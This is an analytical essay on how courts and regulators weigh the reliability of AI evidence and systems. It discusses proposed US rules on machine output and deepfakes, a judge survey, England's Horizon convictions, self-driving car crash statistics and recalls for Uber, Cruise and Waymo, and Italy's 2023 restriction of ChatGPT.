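Proposed Rule 707 covers output that everyone agrees came from a machine. Suppose a police employee runs a photograph through facial recognition software and tells the jury that the software matched it to the defendant. If a human expert had compared the faces, Rule 702 would require the judge to find it more likely than not that the opinion would help the jury, was based on enough facts or data, and came from reliable methods applied reliably to the case. Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply to an employee who only pressed the button. Rule 707 would apply the same tests to the software's output whenever a party offers it without an expert.

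Draft Rule 901(c) covers deepfakes, which are realistic images, video or audio that someone has fabricated with AI.

| Rule | Who must show something | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 901 today | The party offering a recording | Enough for a reasonable jury to find it genuine |
| Draft Rule 901(c), first step | The party calling it a deepfake | Enough for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated at least part of it |
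| Draft Rule 901(c), second step | The party offering it | That it is more likely than not genuine, in the judge's view |
| Proposed Rule 707 | The party offering machine output without an expert | That it is more likely than not reliable, in the judge's view |

A judge who thinks there is a 40% chance that a recording is genuine may have to admit it today, because a reasonable jury could disagree. The draft rule would require the judge to exclude it once the challenger had completed the first step. In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a 2026 case in Virginia, the defendant said that a recorded phone call was a deepfake. The judge held a hearing and admitted the recording because a witness knew the defendant's voice. In the May 2026 agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, objects that recognizing a voice proves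 little because deepfakes can fool people who know it.

The first step would discourage the opposite abuse of calling genuine evidence fake without any reason. Lawyers call the advantage dishonest people gain from this the "liar's dividend".

It is hard to decide how much evidence a challenger should have to produce at the first step. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes a discussion of this problem at the May meeting. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked how anyone could produce evidence against an undetectable fake. Capra admitted the difficulty but thought there would often be clues, such as which device the file came from. Judge Jesse Furman, the committee's chair, worried that the step might be too easy, since a defendant could simply swear not to be the person in the video. The draft could therefore fail honest people who face an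 excellent fake and still help anyone willing to lie under oath.

### A survey of federal trial judges

In late 2024 the committee believed that courts had handled forged evidence adequately for years and didn't yet need a special rule. Some experts thought this too cautious (Law360, *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*). A year later several judges wanted to know more before proposing anything, and Furman suggested a survey (Bloomberg Government, *Judiciary Panel Debates AI, Deepfakes as Shutdown Continues*).

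On January 15, 2026, the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research arm, sent a survey to all federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges and to the judges of two specialized courts. Of the roughly 2,070 judges it asked, 931 (45%) had replied by January 30. The main question was whether any litigants in their cases had "challenged the introduction of a video, photograph, or audio item" on the grounds "that it is a deepfake". Of the 929 judges who answered that question, 15 (1.6%) said yes.

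Ten of the 15 judges had seen one challenge in 2024 and 2025, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four. That makes about 24 to 28 challenges, some of which weren't really about deepfakes. The researchers could trace only four cases. One was a dispute over a zoomed-in clip from a genuine recording. In another, the judge rejected the challenger's expert report because it was late, and so never decided whether the video was fake. The court file for the third contained no dispute about evidence. The fourth was a criminal case in Texas. Two other judges said the doubts in their cases never became a challenge they had to decide.

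The survey counted challenges, not fakes. Suppose parties offer N recordings, a share p of them are fake, and opponents challenge a share d of the fakes and a share f of the genuine ones. The number of challenges is then

N[pd + (1 − p)f]

A low number may mean that fakes are rare (a small p) or that people seldom notice them (a small d, the detection rate). If 12 of the roughly 25 challenges concerned actual fakes and opponents challenged half of all fakes, these judges saw 24 fakes. If opponents challenged only one fake in 100, the judges saw 1,200. The survey results are consistent with both possibilities. The survey also didn't measure how many recordings each judge had handled, so the 1.6% is a share of judges, not of recordings.

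The detection rate is probably much lower for deepfakes than for fabricated citations, because there is no database for checking recordings. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, showed three leading chatbots 20 videos made with OpenAI's video generator after removing the watermarks. The chatbots failed to recognize them as AI-generated 78% to 95% of the time. Chatbots are not forensic tools, but specialized detectors also become much less accurate outside the laboratory, according to an article by the forensic examiner Lars Daniel that Capra reproduces.

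Capra's memo discusses seven recent state and federal cases involving claims or suspicions of deepfakes. A court found a deepfake in only one, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute. The plaintiffs had submitted videos of a supposed witness who spoke in a monotone and whose mouth didn't match the words. The judge dismissed the lawsuit, but remained suspicious of other exhibits and said the court had no time, money or expertise to examine them. Capra calls the *Mendones* deepfake one of the worst ever. Courts will catch the crudest fakes first, so the known cases are a poor guide to the fakes that go undetected.

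The survey is better evidence of how often judges would use Rule 901(c), since the rule applies only when someone makes a challenge. It found a few dozen challenges among 929 judges over two years, which suggests that federal judges would rarely need the rule yet. State courts may need a similar rule sooner. Judges have reported deepfakes in family cases, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*, and state courts often copy the federal rules.

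The survey also asked whether the rules should change. Of the judges who had never met a challenge, 55% said yes (487 of 889), compared with five of the 15 who had. That gap could be due to chance, and 15 judges are too few to show that experience makes judges less worried. Among judges without experience, 82% said they would require a challenger to show something before they looked into a deepfake claim, which is the first step of Rule 901(c). Of the 17 judges who answered a question about what they had actually done, only eight had required it.

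### The Texas indictment

In the Texas case, an informant gave the federal government false audiovisual evidence, which led to the indictment of an innocent person. The government later had the case dismissed without explaining why. The details came out in open court only in January 2026, when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice.

Furman told the committee that this "anecdote" suggested deepfake problems were emerging. But the researchers describe the evidence only as false, and Brinsa (2026) notes in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that nobody has established that generative AI produced it. The informant may have staged or edited a recording by older methods.

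However the recording was made, it got past investigators, prosecutors and a grand jury, and an innocent person faced a criminal charge. The case is good evidence of how serious a successful fake can be. It also shows that a search of court rulings would miss such fakes, because no judge ruled on whether this recording was genuine. The rulemakers heard about it because one judge mentioned it in a survey reply.

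It can't show how many similar cases there are. A low count of challenges offers little reassurance about unnoticed fakes, but the possibility of unnoticed fakes isn't evidence that they are common, since someone could raise that possibility just as easily if there were none.

Rule 901(c) would not have prevented the indictment. The rules of evidence, except those on privilege, don't apply to grand juries, and the draft rule covers only fabrications made with generative AI. Checks by investigators would have been more useful. Daniel recommends examining the phone or computer that a recording supposedly came from, where other files, logs and timestamps may contradict it.

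### The decision to wait

Rule 707 was further along than Rule 901(c). The committee approved it for public comment in spring 2025, and the comment period opened that August. By the February 2026 deadline, the rule had drawn 59 written comments. Furman counted three in favor of the rule as written, 27 in favor with changes and 27 against. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed it as a way to stop parties from using AI to avoid the tests that human experts face (ACTL's *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows, Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*). The Washington Legal Foundation shared that aim but argued that the wording would let in more unreliable evidence (WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026)).

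Commenters and committee members also disagreed about whether parties were already offering AI evidence without an expert. Shapiro said that the Justice Department had not seen this and would rather have no Rule 707. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, said that defenders were already seeing it. Her example was software that copies a phone's contents and also infers relationships between the people in its messages. The survey had asked only about deepfakes, so the committee had no count to settle the dispute.

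The comments improved the draft. Many commenters thought "machine-generated" evidence was too broad, so the revised version applies only to AI. It also requires advance notice and, in most cases, an expert to explain to the judge why the output is reliable. In exceptional cases a party could rely on other proof, such as "convincing validation tests and objective studies indicating a low rate of error". Judges would also consider whether anyone had tested the system under conditions like those of the case, and whether the testers were independent of its developer. A judge applying the rule would therefore have to ask how often a particular tool is wrong, which none of the early standing orders on AI required.

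On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to advance either rule. The changes to Rule 707 were large enough to need a new round of comments, and members wanted to hear from technical experts first. According to Furman's report, the committee waited on Rule 901(c) because courts had faced few possible deepfakes and only 15 judges in the survey had dealt with the issue. The committee that reviews its work met on June 3 and 4 and received both drafts for information only.

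Law360's *Judiciary Cites AI Deepfakes In Opposing Courtroom Cameras* reports that the federal judiciary's policymaking body raised deepfakes as an objection to bills that would allow cameras in federal courtrooms. This objection can be consistent with treating deepfakes as negligible in other settings, because trial footage could help people make fakes that never come before a court.

The committee planned a symposium for its fall meeting on October 15, with one panel of AI experts and one of trial lawyers, to discuss whether either rule was necessary and how to word it. The next day IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Meta had warned that deepfakes could challenge American courts. The report supports the suspicion that the detection rate is low but does not estimate how many fakes there are. The most recent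 account, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project. The obstacles include the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI.

### The English presumption and the Horizon cases

English courts made the opposite mistake with an ordinary accounting system. They presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless someone produced evidence that it hadn't.

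The presumption grew out of older cases about mechanical devices such as traffic lights and speedometers. Parliament set a stricter rule for computers in section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which required prosecutors who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section because it considered the requirement burdensome and accepted the view that most computer errors either are obvious at once or result from data-entry mistakes. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, and from 2000 the old presumption applied to computers in criminal cases.

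The Post Office was installing its Horizon accounting system in branches across the country at about the same time. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often blamed the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and the Post Office itself brought most of the prosecutions.

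The presumption made these cases much easier to bring, because prosecutors didn't have to prove that Horizon worked unless the defendant first produced some evidence that it might not have. But the Post Office and Fujitsu, which ran the system, held the records of known faults. Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant, after her lawyers asked for more of Horizon's data and failed to get it.

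Courts could apply the presumption without knowing Horizon's error rate, and even a low error rate could have misled them. Suppose 12,000 branches balanced their accounts once a month and Horizon created a serious false shortfall in one balance out of 10,000. It would be right 99.99% of the time but still produce about 14 false shortfalls a year. If another 14 subpostmasters a year really stole money, software errors would account for half of the suspicious shortfalls. A court trying one of these people would need to know what share of unexplained shortfalls came from errors, and Horizon's accuracy across all accounts would be little help in working that out.

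In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, holding that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in May 2024. These steps left the presumption in place for other defendants. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how criminal courts should treat material that software produces.

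American law already requires more of the party offering computer evidence. Rule 901(b)(9) lets that party authenticate a system's output by showing that the system "produces an accurate result", although the standard of proof is low. The revised Rule 707 would require much stronger proof, but it probably wouldn't cover a system like Horizon. It defines AI as machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, and a program that adds up a branch's takings does none of these in the ordinary sense. Narrowing the rule to AI addressed a fair complaint that it was too broad, but it also left out the kind of software behind the worst known failure of computer evidence.

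### What waiting costs

If the committee had published Rule 901(c) in the summer of 2026, the rule could have taken effect on December 1, 2028, at the earliest. Waiting another year moves the earliest date to December 2029. A judge can issue a standing order much faster, but can't use it to change the standard of proof in a federal rule.

Capra argued that this slowness was a reason to publish early, since the committee could collect comments for a year and withdraw the draft if deepfakes remained rare. One member replied that the public expects a published proposal to be ready for adoption, and that there are other ways to gather information. The committee compromised by keeping a polished draft in reserve. That saves drafting time, but if fakes suddenly became common, the comments and reviews would still take more than two years.

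Edward Cheng, a law professor whose essay Capra excerpts, thinks no rule is needed even then. He argues that people trust recordings because forgeries used to be rare, and that if forgeries become common, jurors will learn to expect them and rely more on the person who presents the recording. Capra answers that jurors will be fooled for a long time first, and that a general distrust of video would count against genuine recordings too. Jurors also seldom find out whether a recording they believed was fake. Without that feedback, they would have to base their adjustment on news stories, which could make them trust recordings too little as easily as too much.

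A New York decision suggests that judges have the same difficulty. In *Matter of M.S.* (February 2026), the state's highest court ruled 4 to 3 that a family court should not have accepted videos that appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child. The majority cited the technical skill of someone who had held the videos and the "increasing prevalence" of deepfakes. The dissenters objected that nobody had produced evidence of fabrication, and two of them warned that a bare claim of "deepfake" might now require an answer. One dissenter quoted draft Rule 901(c) as the better approach. An Iowa appeal court reached the result the draft would require, but under existing law, when it rejected a deepfake claim because the defendant had no evidence for it. Existing law can therefore work, but the New York case is a reason to give judges clearer instructions.

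Guidance can do some of this without a binding rule. In October 2026 the Canadian Judicial Council published advice for judges, which the lawyer Kyla Lee (2026) summarizes in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*. The council advises judges not to accept a claim of fakery merely because the technology exists, but also not to dismiss one without considering it. The advice creates no new law, so judges can revise it as the technology changes. But it also can't raise the standard of proof, the change Furman considers the main innovation in Rule 901(c).

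Adopting a rule early could entrench the wrong distinction between AI-generated fakes and other forgeries. Judge James Dever, who chairs the reviewing committee, asked why the draft should treat generative AI differently from other forgery. Capra answered that generative AI makes fakes easier to produce and harder to detect. That is true now, but Shapiro warned that the balance between generators and detectors might be quite different in two years.

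On the evidence available in May, waiting on Rule 901(c) was reasonable. Challenges were rare, judges could already demand some basis for them, and the rule would not have covered the most serious known case. The case for delaying Rule 707 is weaker, because a defendant may have no practical way to show that AI output is wrong, and the committee never counted how often parties offer such output without an expert. The same researchers could ask judges for that count. They could also repeat the deepfake survey each year and ask how many recordings each judge had admitted. To find the fakes that nobody challenged, they would need to take a random sample of those recordings and examine the devices they came from.

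## Regulators and self-driving cars, 2018 to 2026

Courts don't know how many filings people draft with AI or how many recordings they offer as evidence. Companies can log every mile their self-driving cars drive, so anyone can compare the cars' crashes per mile with the human rate. If knowing such totals is enough to keep trust calibrated, regulators of these cars should have followed failure rates more closely than judges did.

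### The death in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system and an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Uber immediately stopped its road tests in every city. Eight days after the crash, Governor Doug Ducey suspended the company's testing in Arizona.

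The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but can't write rules, took 20 months to publish its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). According to Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture*, the car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system kept reclassifying her. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that Uber's design did not account for jaywalkers. The system identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop safely.

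The operator was looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It also faulted Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little to counter the complacency that comes from monitoring an automated system. The NTSB listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's weak oversight as other factors. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) quotes the board's chairman as saying that Uber "did not make safety the top priority".

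These findings describe how the system and the company failed, and one crash was enough to establish them. Ducey didn't have them when he acted, but he did have some evidence about the rate. Uber's cars had driven roughly three million miles by then. At the human rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the chance of at least one death in that distance is about 3%. At ten times the human rate it is about 28%, so the crash favored the higher rate by almost nine to one. Ducey was in much the same position as a judge who finds a false citation among ten fully checked filings, because a death in a test car never goes unnoticed. (The ratio is a little too high, since several companies were testing and people singled out Uber only after its crash.)

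### What California held against Cruise

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour, according to Smart Cities Dive. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for public service (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023).

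The California DMV objected mainly to what the Cruise taxi did after hitting the woman, rather than to the collision itself. It concluded that Cruise's cars might be unable to respond to such a crash without putting the pedestrian at risk of further injury. According to Government Fleet, Cruise said its simulations showed that one of its taxis would have avoided the woman had it been in the human driver's place.

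The California DMV also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. According to the DMV's order, Cruise showed officials a video at a meeting on October 3 that ended when the taxi first stopped, and didn't mention that the taxi had moved again. The DMV received the rest of the footage on October 13, after another agency had told it about the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the full video several times on October 3, but the DMV stood by its account, Bloomberg News reported. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report with federal regulators that left out the dragging.

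Neither ground was based on a crash rate. The dragging showed that the software could fail to recognize a person under the car, and it would presumably fail again in the same situation, however rare that was. In its defense, Cruise said its cars had been safer than a human benchmark over more than five million miles. That may have been true of ordinary crashes, but five million miles is far too few to compare death rates.

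The charge of dishonesty still matters to anyone who judges safety by crash rates, because regulators get most of their crash data from the companies. If a company leaves the worst part out of one report, its other reports deserve less trust, and so does any crash rate calculated from them. A regulator could reasonably suspend a permit for that reason even if the reported rate was very low.

Both states stopped only the company involved. Waymo, a competitor owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, kept operating in San Francisco and drove 13.5 million miles there without a human driver in 2024. The states' response was much narrower than a standing order on all "artificial intelligence". It was also narrower than the response of participants in Longoni and colleagues' experiments, who generalized from one algorithm to another.

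### How many miles it takes

The 3/n rule, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate of a system that has not yet failed, also applies to miles driven. If a fleet causes deaths at a rate of r per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n.

In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research institute, calculated that a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, no developer had logged much more than a million autonomous miles.

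The test is also hard to pass. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles, so it would pass only one time in 20. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Injury rates are much easier to study than death rates. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a self-driving fleet's rate is no higher. Regulators could in principle have learned something about injuries from Cruise's five million miles. But even with no deaths, those miles would have ruled out only death rates above 60 per 100 million miles, about 55 times the human rate.

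### Waymo compared with human drivers

The best independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), not yet published in a journal, compares crashes on surface streets in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read companies' descriptions of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers. Nobody reported a fatal crash involving a car of this kind in those years.

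Waymo's newer figures, which cover 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, show 82% fewer crashes causing injury than its benchmark for human drivers. Waymo builds the benchmark from police reports in the same areas, giving more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the benchmark's count of injury crashes because about a third go unreported. The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's own researchers, the latest of which covered 56.7 million miles. The table gives the main types of crash.

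| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. That was the smallest reduction, probably because careful driving can't always prevent a car from being hit from behind.

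Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human driver a "way too low" bar, and the average crash rate does include drivers who are drunk, tired or on the phone. Waymo replies that nobody can calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The average driver is the right comparison for a regulator deciding whether robotaxis make the streets safer than they are now, but it doesn't show whether the cars are as safe as they could be.

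Another problem is that driverless cars are sometimes empty, which leaves fewer people to injure in a crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined federal reports from all companies and found that 28% of driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of crashes with human drivers. When the driverless car carried a passenger, the share was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. The paper measured how severe crashes were, not how often they happened. Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes in which any airbag inflated, and its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

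The companies also write the descriptions that researchers rely on. Jang used a language model to read them. In 26 cases, the recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car had struck the other car, but the model identified this in only 7. Teoh and colleagues read the same kind of text, so they may have missed some serious crashes. But they would have had to miss about 140, in addition to the 64 they found, to erase Waymo's advantage.

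Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers depends heavily on which crashes are counted. In San Francisco, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes 35% below the human rate, while Waymo puts its rate of injury crashes 90% below. In Austin, IIHS found Waymo's rate 4% higher than the human rate, though from a small sample.

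Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths. Its figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death. Human drivers would have had 58 over the same distance. If none of the three was fatal, the upper 95% confidence limit on the fatal crash rate is 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human death rate. If all three were fatal, the limit is 2.9. The question Kalra and Paddock asked ten years ago is still open, even though Waymo has now driven a distance that once seemed impractical.

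### What companies have to report

Since 2014, California has required companies testing self-driving cars to report any crash that causes injury or damage. In 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, added a similar national requirement with its Standing General Order. The order at first required companies to report almost any physical contact. Since June 16, 2025, its thresholds have been closer to those at which people have to call the police.

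NHTSA collected these reports mainly to find defects, and the raw counts are a poor guide to crash rates. Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 records. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, about a quarter of which happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash. Of the remaining 736 crashes, they considered only 159 serious enough that a person might have reported them. Counting the raw records would overstate the number of such crashes about tenfold. A fall in reports after the 2025 change may also reflect the new thresholds rather than safer cars.

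The larger gap is that no national rule requires companies to report the miles they drive. Waymo does so voluntarily. Teoh and colleagues counted 50 police-reportable crashes by Cruise and 10 by Zoox, but without mileage they could not tell whether either company crashed more often than human drivers. For every company except Waymo, a federal regulator knows the number of crashes but not the rate, and courts have the same problem with false citations.

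The reports also cover only crashes. A car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone may never appear in them.

### Waymo incidents in 2025 and 2026

Most of the incidents that brought regulators' attention to Waymo in these two years involved no collision.

| Incident | Response | Evidence given |
|---|---|---|
| Cars passed stopped school buses, 2025 | Federal investigation, recall, and a federal check on the recall | Repeated incidents; miles driven |
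| A car hit a child near a school, January 2026 | Federal investigations | One crash, one injury |
| A car drove into floodwater, April 2026 | Recall of nearly 3,800 cars | One incident |
| Cars entered closed freeway lanes, spring 2026 | Waymo's own freeway pause, then a recall of 3,871 cars | More than a dozen incidents |
| Cars entered another closure and tried to pass a police roadblock, November 2026 | California's freeway ban, then two recalls of all 4,488 cars | Repetition after earlier fixes |

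A recall of this kind usually means a software update, so the cars can often stay on the road.

When NHTSA opened the school bus investigation in October 2025, it treated Waymo's mileage as a reason for more concern. The fleet had by then driven over 100 million miles, and CBT News reports that the agency thought this made earlier, similar incidents highly likely. It was right, as the school district in Austin, Texas, had issued Waymo 20 citations for school bus violations by December 5, according to SlashGear's *Are Waymo Robotaxis Putting School Children At Risk?*. Waymo refused the district's request to keep its cars away while buses were running, but announced a recall the next day.

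In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 cars to check whether that recall had worked, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the agency noted most of the reported incidents came after the new software was in place. The fix may still have helped, because Waymo's mileage was growing fast. Its cars drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026 alone, as many as in the whole IIHS study. Most incidents could have come after the update even if the fix had halved their rate. But any incidents after the update show that the fix was incomplete.

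NHTSA can open an investigation after a single crash, as it did in the child's case. The opening notice (NHTSA, 2026) lists one injury and covers an estimated 3,067 cars. According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Waymo said that its car had slowed from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The estimate for the human driver comes from Waymo's own model. If it is correct, the crash is as much evidence for the car as against it, but an investigation is a sensible way to find out and places little burden on the public.

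California's freeway ban was more drastic. Waymo paused its freeway service in May after its cars drove into construction zones. The recall followed in June, and eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* notes that the cars stayed off freeways until they had new software. On November 5, after service had resumed, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and a video of it spread widely (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

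The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. In a statement to KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, 2026), the DMV cited an "imminent hazard" from "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working, and said that earlier corrective measures had not prevented them. Waymo answered that nobody had been hurt and that these were "largely isolated incidents", but neither it nor the DMV gave a rate to show how frequent they were. Waymo also suspended freeway trips in its other markets. Later that month it recalled its entire fleet over how the cars handled closed lanes and police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

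### Whether having a denominator changed decisions

The regulators' stated reasons suggest that crash rates made little difference. California didn't mention them when it suspended Cruise or when it banned Waymo from freeways, and NHTSA used mileage only to argue about how many incidents it had missed. The freeway ban, in November, came within a week of a viral video. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, had warned in July against "overreactions caused by a single viral video", according to Smart Cities Dive.

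The ban was not simply a reaction to the video, though. The DMV also had a pattern of similar failures and a fix that had not worked, which is better evidence than any single clip. It was also right to hold the whole fleet responsible for what a few cars did, because they run the same software. (For the same reason, three cars entering one closure are closer to one failure than to three.)

The scope of the decisions did change. Uber and Cruise had to stop all driverless or experimental driving in the states concerned, while Waymo could keep carrying passengers on surface streets, where its record is strongest. The narrower ban is what a regulator who followed accident rates would choose, but it may have nothing to do with those rates, since nobody had died or suffered a serious injury in the November incidents and the DMV didn't accuse Waymo of hiding anything. Better accident figures also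 don't always change people's judgments. The judges in the taxi experiments blamed the self-driving car more even after reading that its accident rate was similar to a human driver's.

Surface-street miles were also the wrong denominator for most of these decisions. Waymo's benchmark excludes freeways because the company has driven too few miles on them, so its 82% reduction in injury crashes doesn't show how safely its cars handle freeway closures. Total freeway miles wouldn't be much better, because they include miles with no closed lanes to enter. The useful rate is the percentage of encountered closures that a car wrongly enters, compared with the percentage for human drivers, who also sometimes drive into work zones.

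Regulators need that comparison more for a ban than for a recall. A recall that removes a fault with new software at little cost is worthwhile however safe the car already is. A ban moves trips to surface streets or to human drivers, and some of those trips will end in crashes. The DMV can't tell whether a ban has prevented more harm than it has caused unless it knows how dangerous the freeway trips were.

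Waymo could supply half of the missing figure from its own records. Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). By the 3/n rule, 3,000 closures in a row without a wrongful entry would put the failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, if the closures were varied enough to count as separate tests. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained people behind the wheel, so it could collect that evidence without first relying on the software alone to keep passengers and road crews safe.

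## Regulators, chatbots and AI agents, 2023 to 2026

Companies that run chatbots and AI agents can log nearly everything their systems do, much as Waymo logs its miles. But they publish few totals, and a conversation that harms someone is much harder to recognize than a crash. Regulators responding to these systems' failures therefore usually had less evidence than the California DMV did.

### Italy's restriction of ChatGPT

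On March 20, 2023, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have shown them subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. On March 30 the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI then blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy.

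The Garante wrote in its later decision to fine OpenAI, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), that press reports about the bug had started the inquiry. It had also mentioned the leak when it announced the order, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023).

*The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four findings as legal grounds under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, and the leak is not one of them. OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data, and it had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. And nothing kept out children under 13, although OpenAI's terms excluded them.

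Most of these findings don't depend on a failure rate. If a service has no age check, one look at the registration page is enough to prove that for every user. But a single wrong answer is enough to make the finding about false information true, so it would apply to any chatbot with an error rate above zero.

The Garante's president signed the order alone because he considered the matter too urgent to wait for the board, which ratified it on April 8. On April 2 the lawyer Carlo Blengino (2023) pointed out on a mailing list that the order gave no reasons for the urgency. ChatGPT had been open to the public since November 30, 2022, and the faults described in the order were about as old. The leak and the press coverage are the most likely explanation for the timing, but probably not the whole explanation, since the Garante had already restricted another chatbot, Replika, in February 2023, partly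 because it did nothing to keep children out.

The Garante soon set out how OpenAI could return. Its order of April 11, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), listed nine measures, seven of them due by April 30. For example, OpenAI had to publish a proper privacy notice, ask users their age, and let people object to the use of their data. It also had to let people correct false information about themselves, or have it deleted if correcting it was technically impossible. None of the measures concerned the bug, which OpenAI had fixed on the day it found it. In its press release *ChatGPT*, Garante Privacy explained that the matter would no longer be urgent once OpenAI complied. ChatGPT was back by April 28, as Chan (2023) reported in *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*. The inquiry continued, according to a statement quoted by The Decoder (2023).

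The restriction was temporary, applied to one service and had clear conditions for being lifted, which is how a regulator should act when it knows little about the size of a problem. However, the conditions were about notices and tools, and ChatGPT returned without anyone having measured whether its statements about people had become more accurate.

In November 2024 the Garante imposed a fine totaling €15 million. It had already counted the people affected, and the amounts within the fine reflect those counts.

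| What the Garante punished | Amount | Its view of the severity |
|---|---|---|
| No established legal basis for training, poor information and no age checks | €9,000,000 | High: 1.8 million monthly users in Italy, and potentially every Italian with information online |
| Failure to run the information campaign it had ordered | €5,680,000 | High: the service's return had depended on it |
| Failure to report the leak to the Garante | €320,000 | Low: up to 440 Italian users, and a quick repair |

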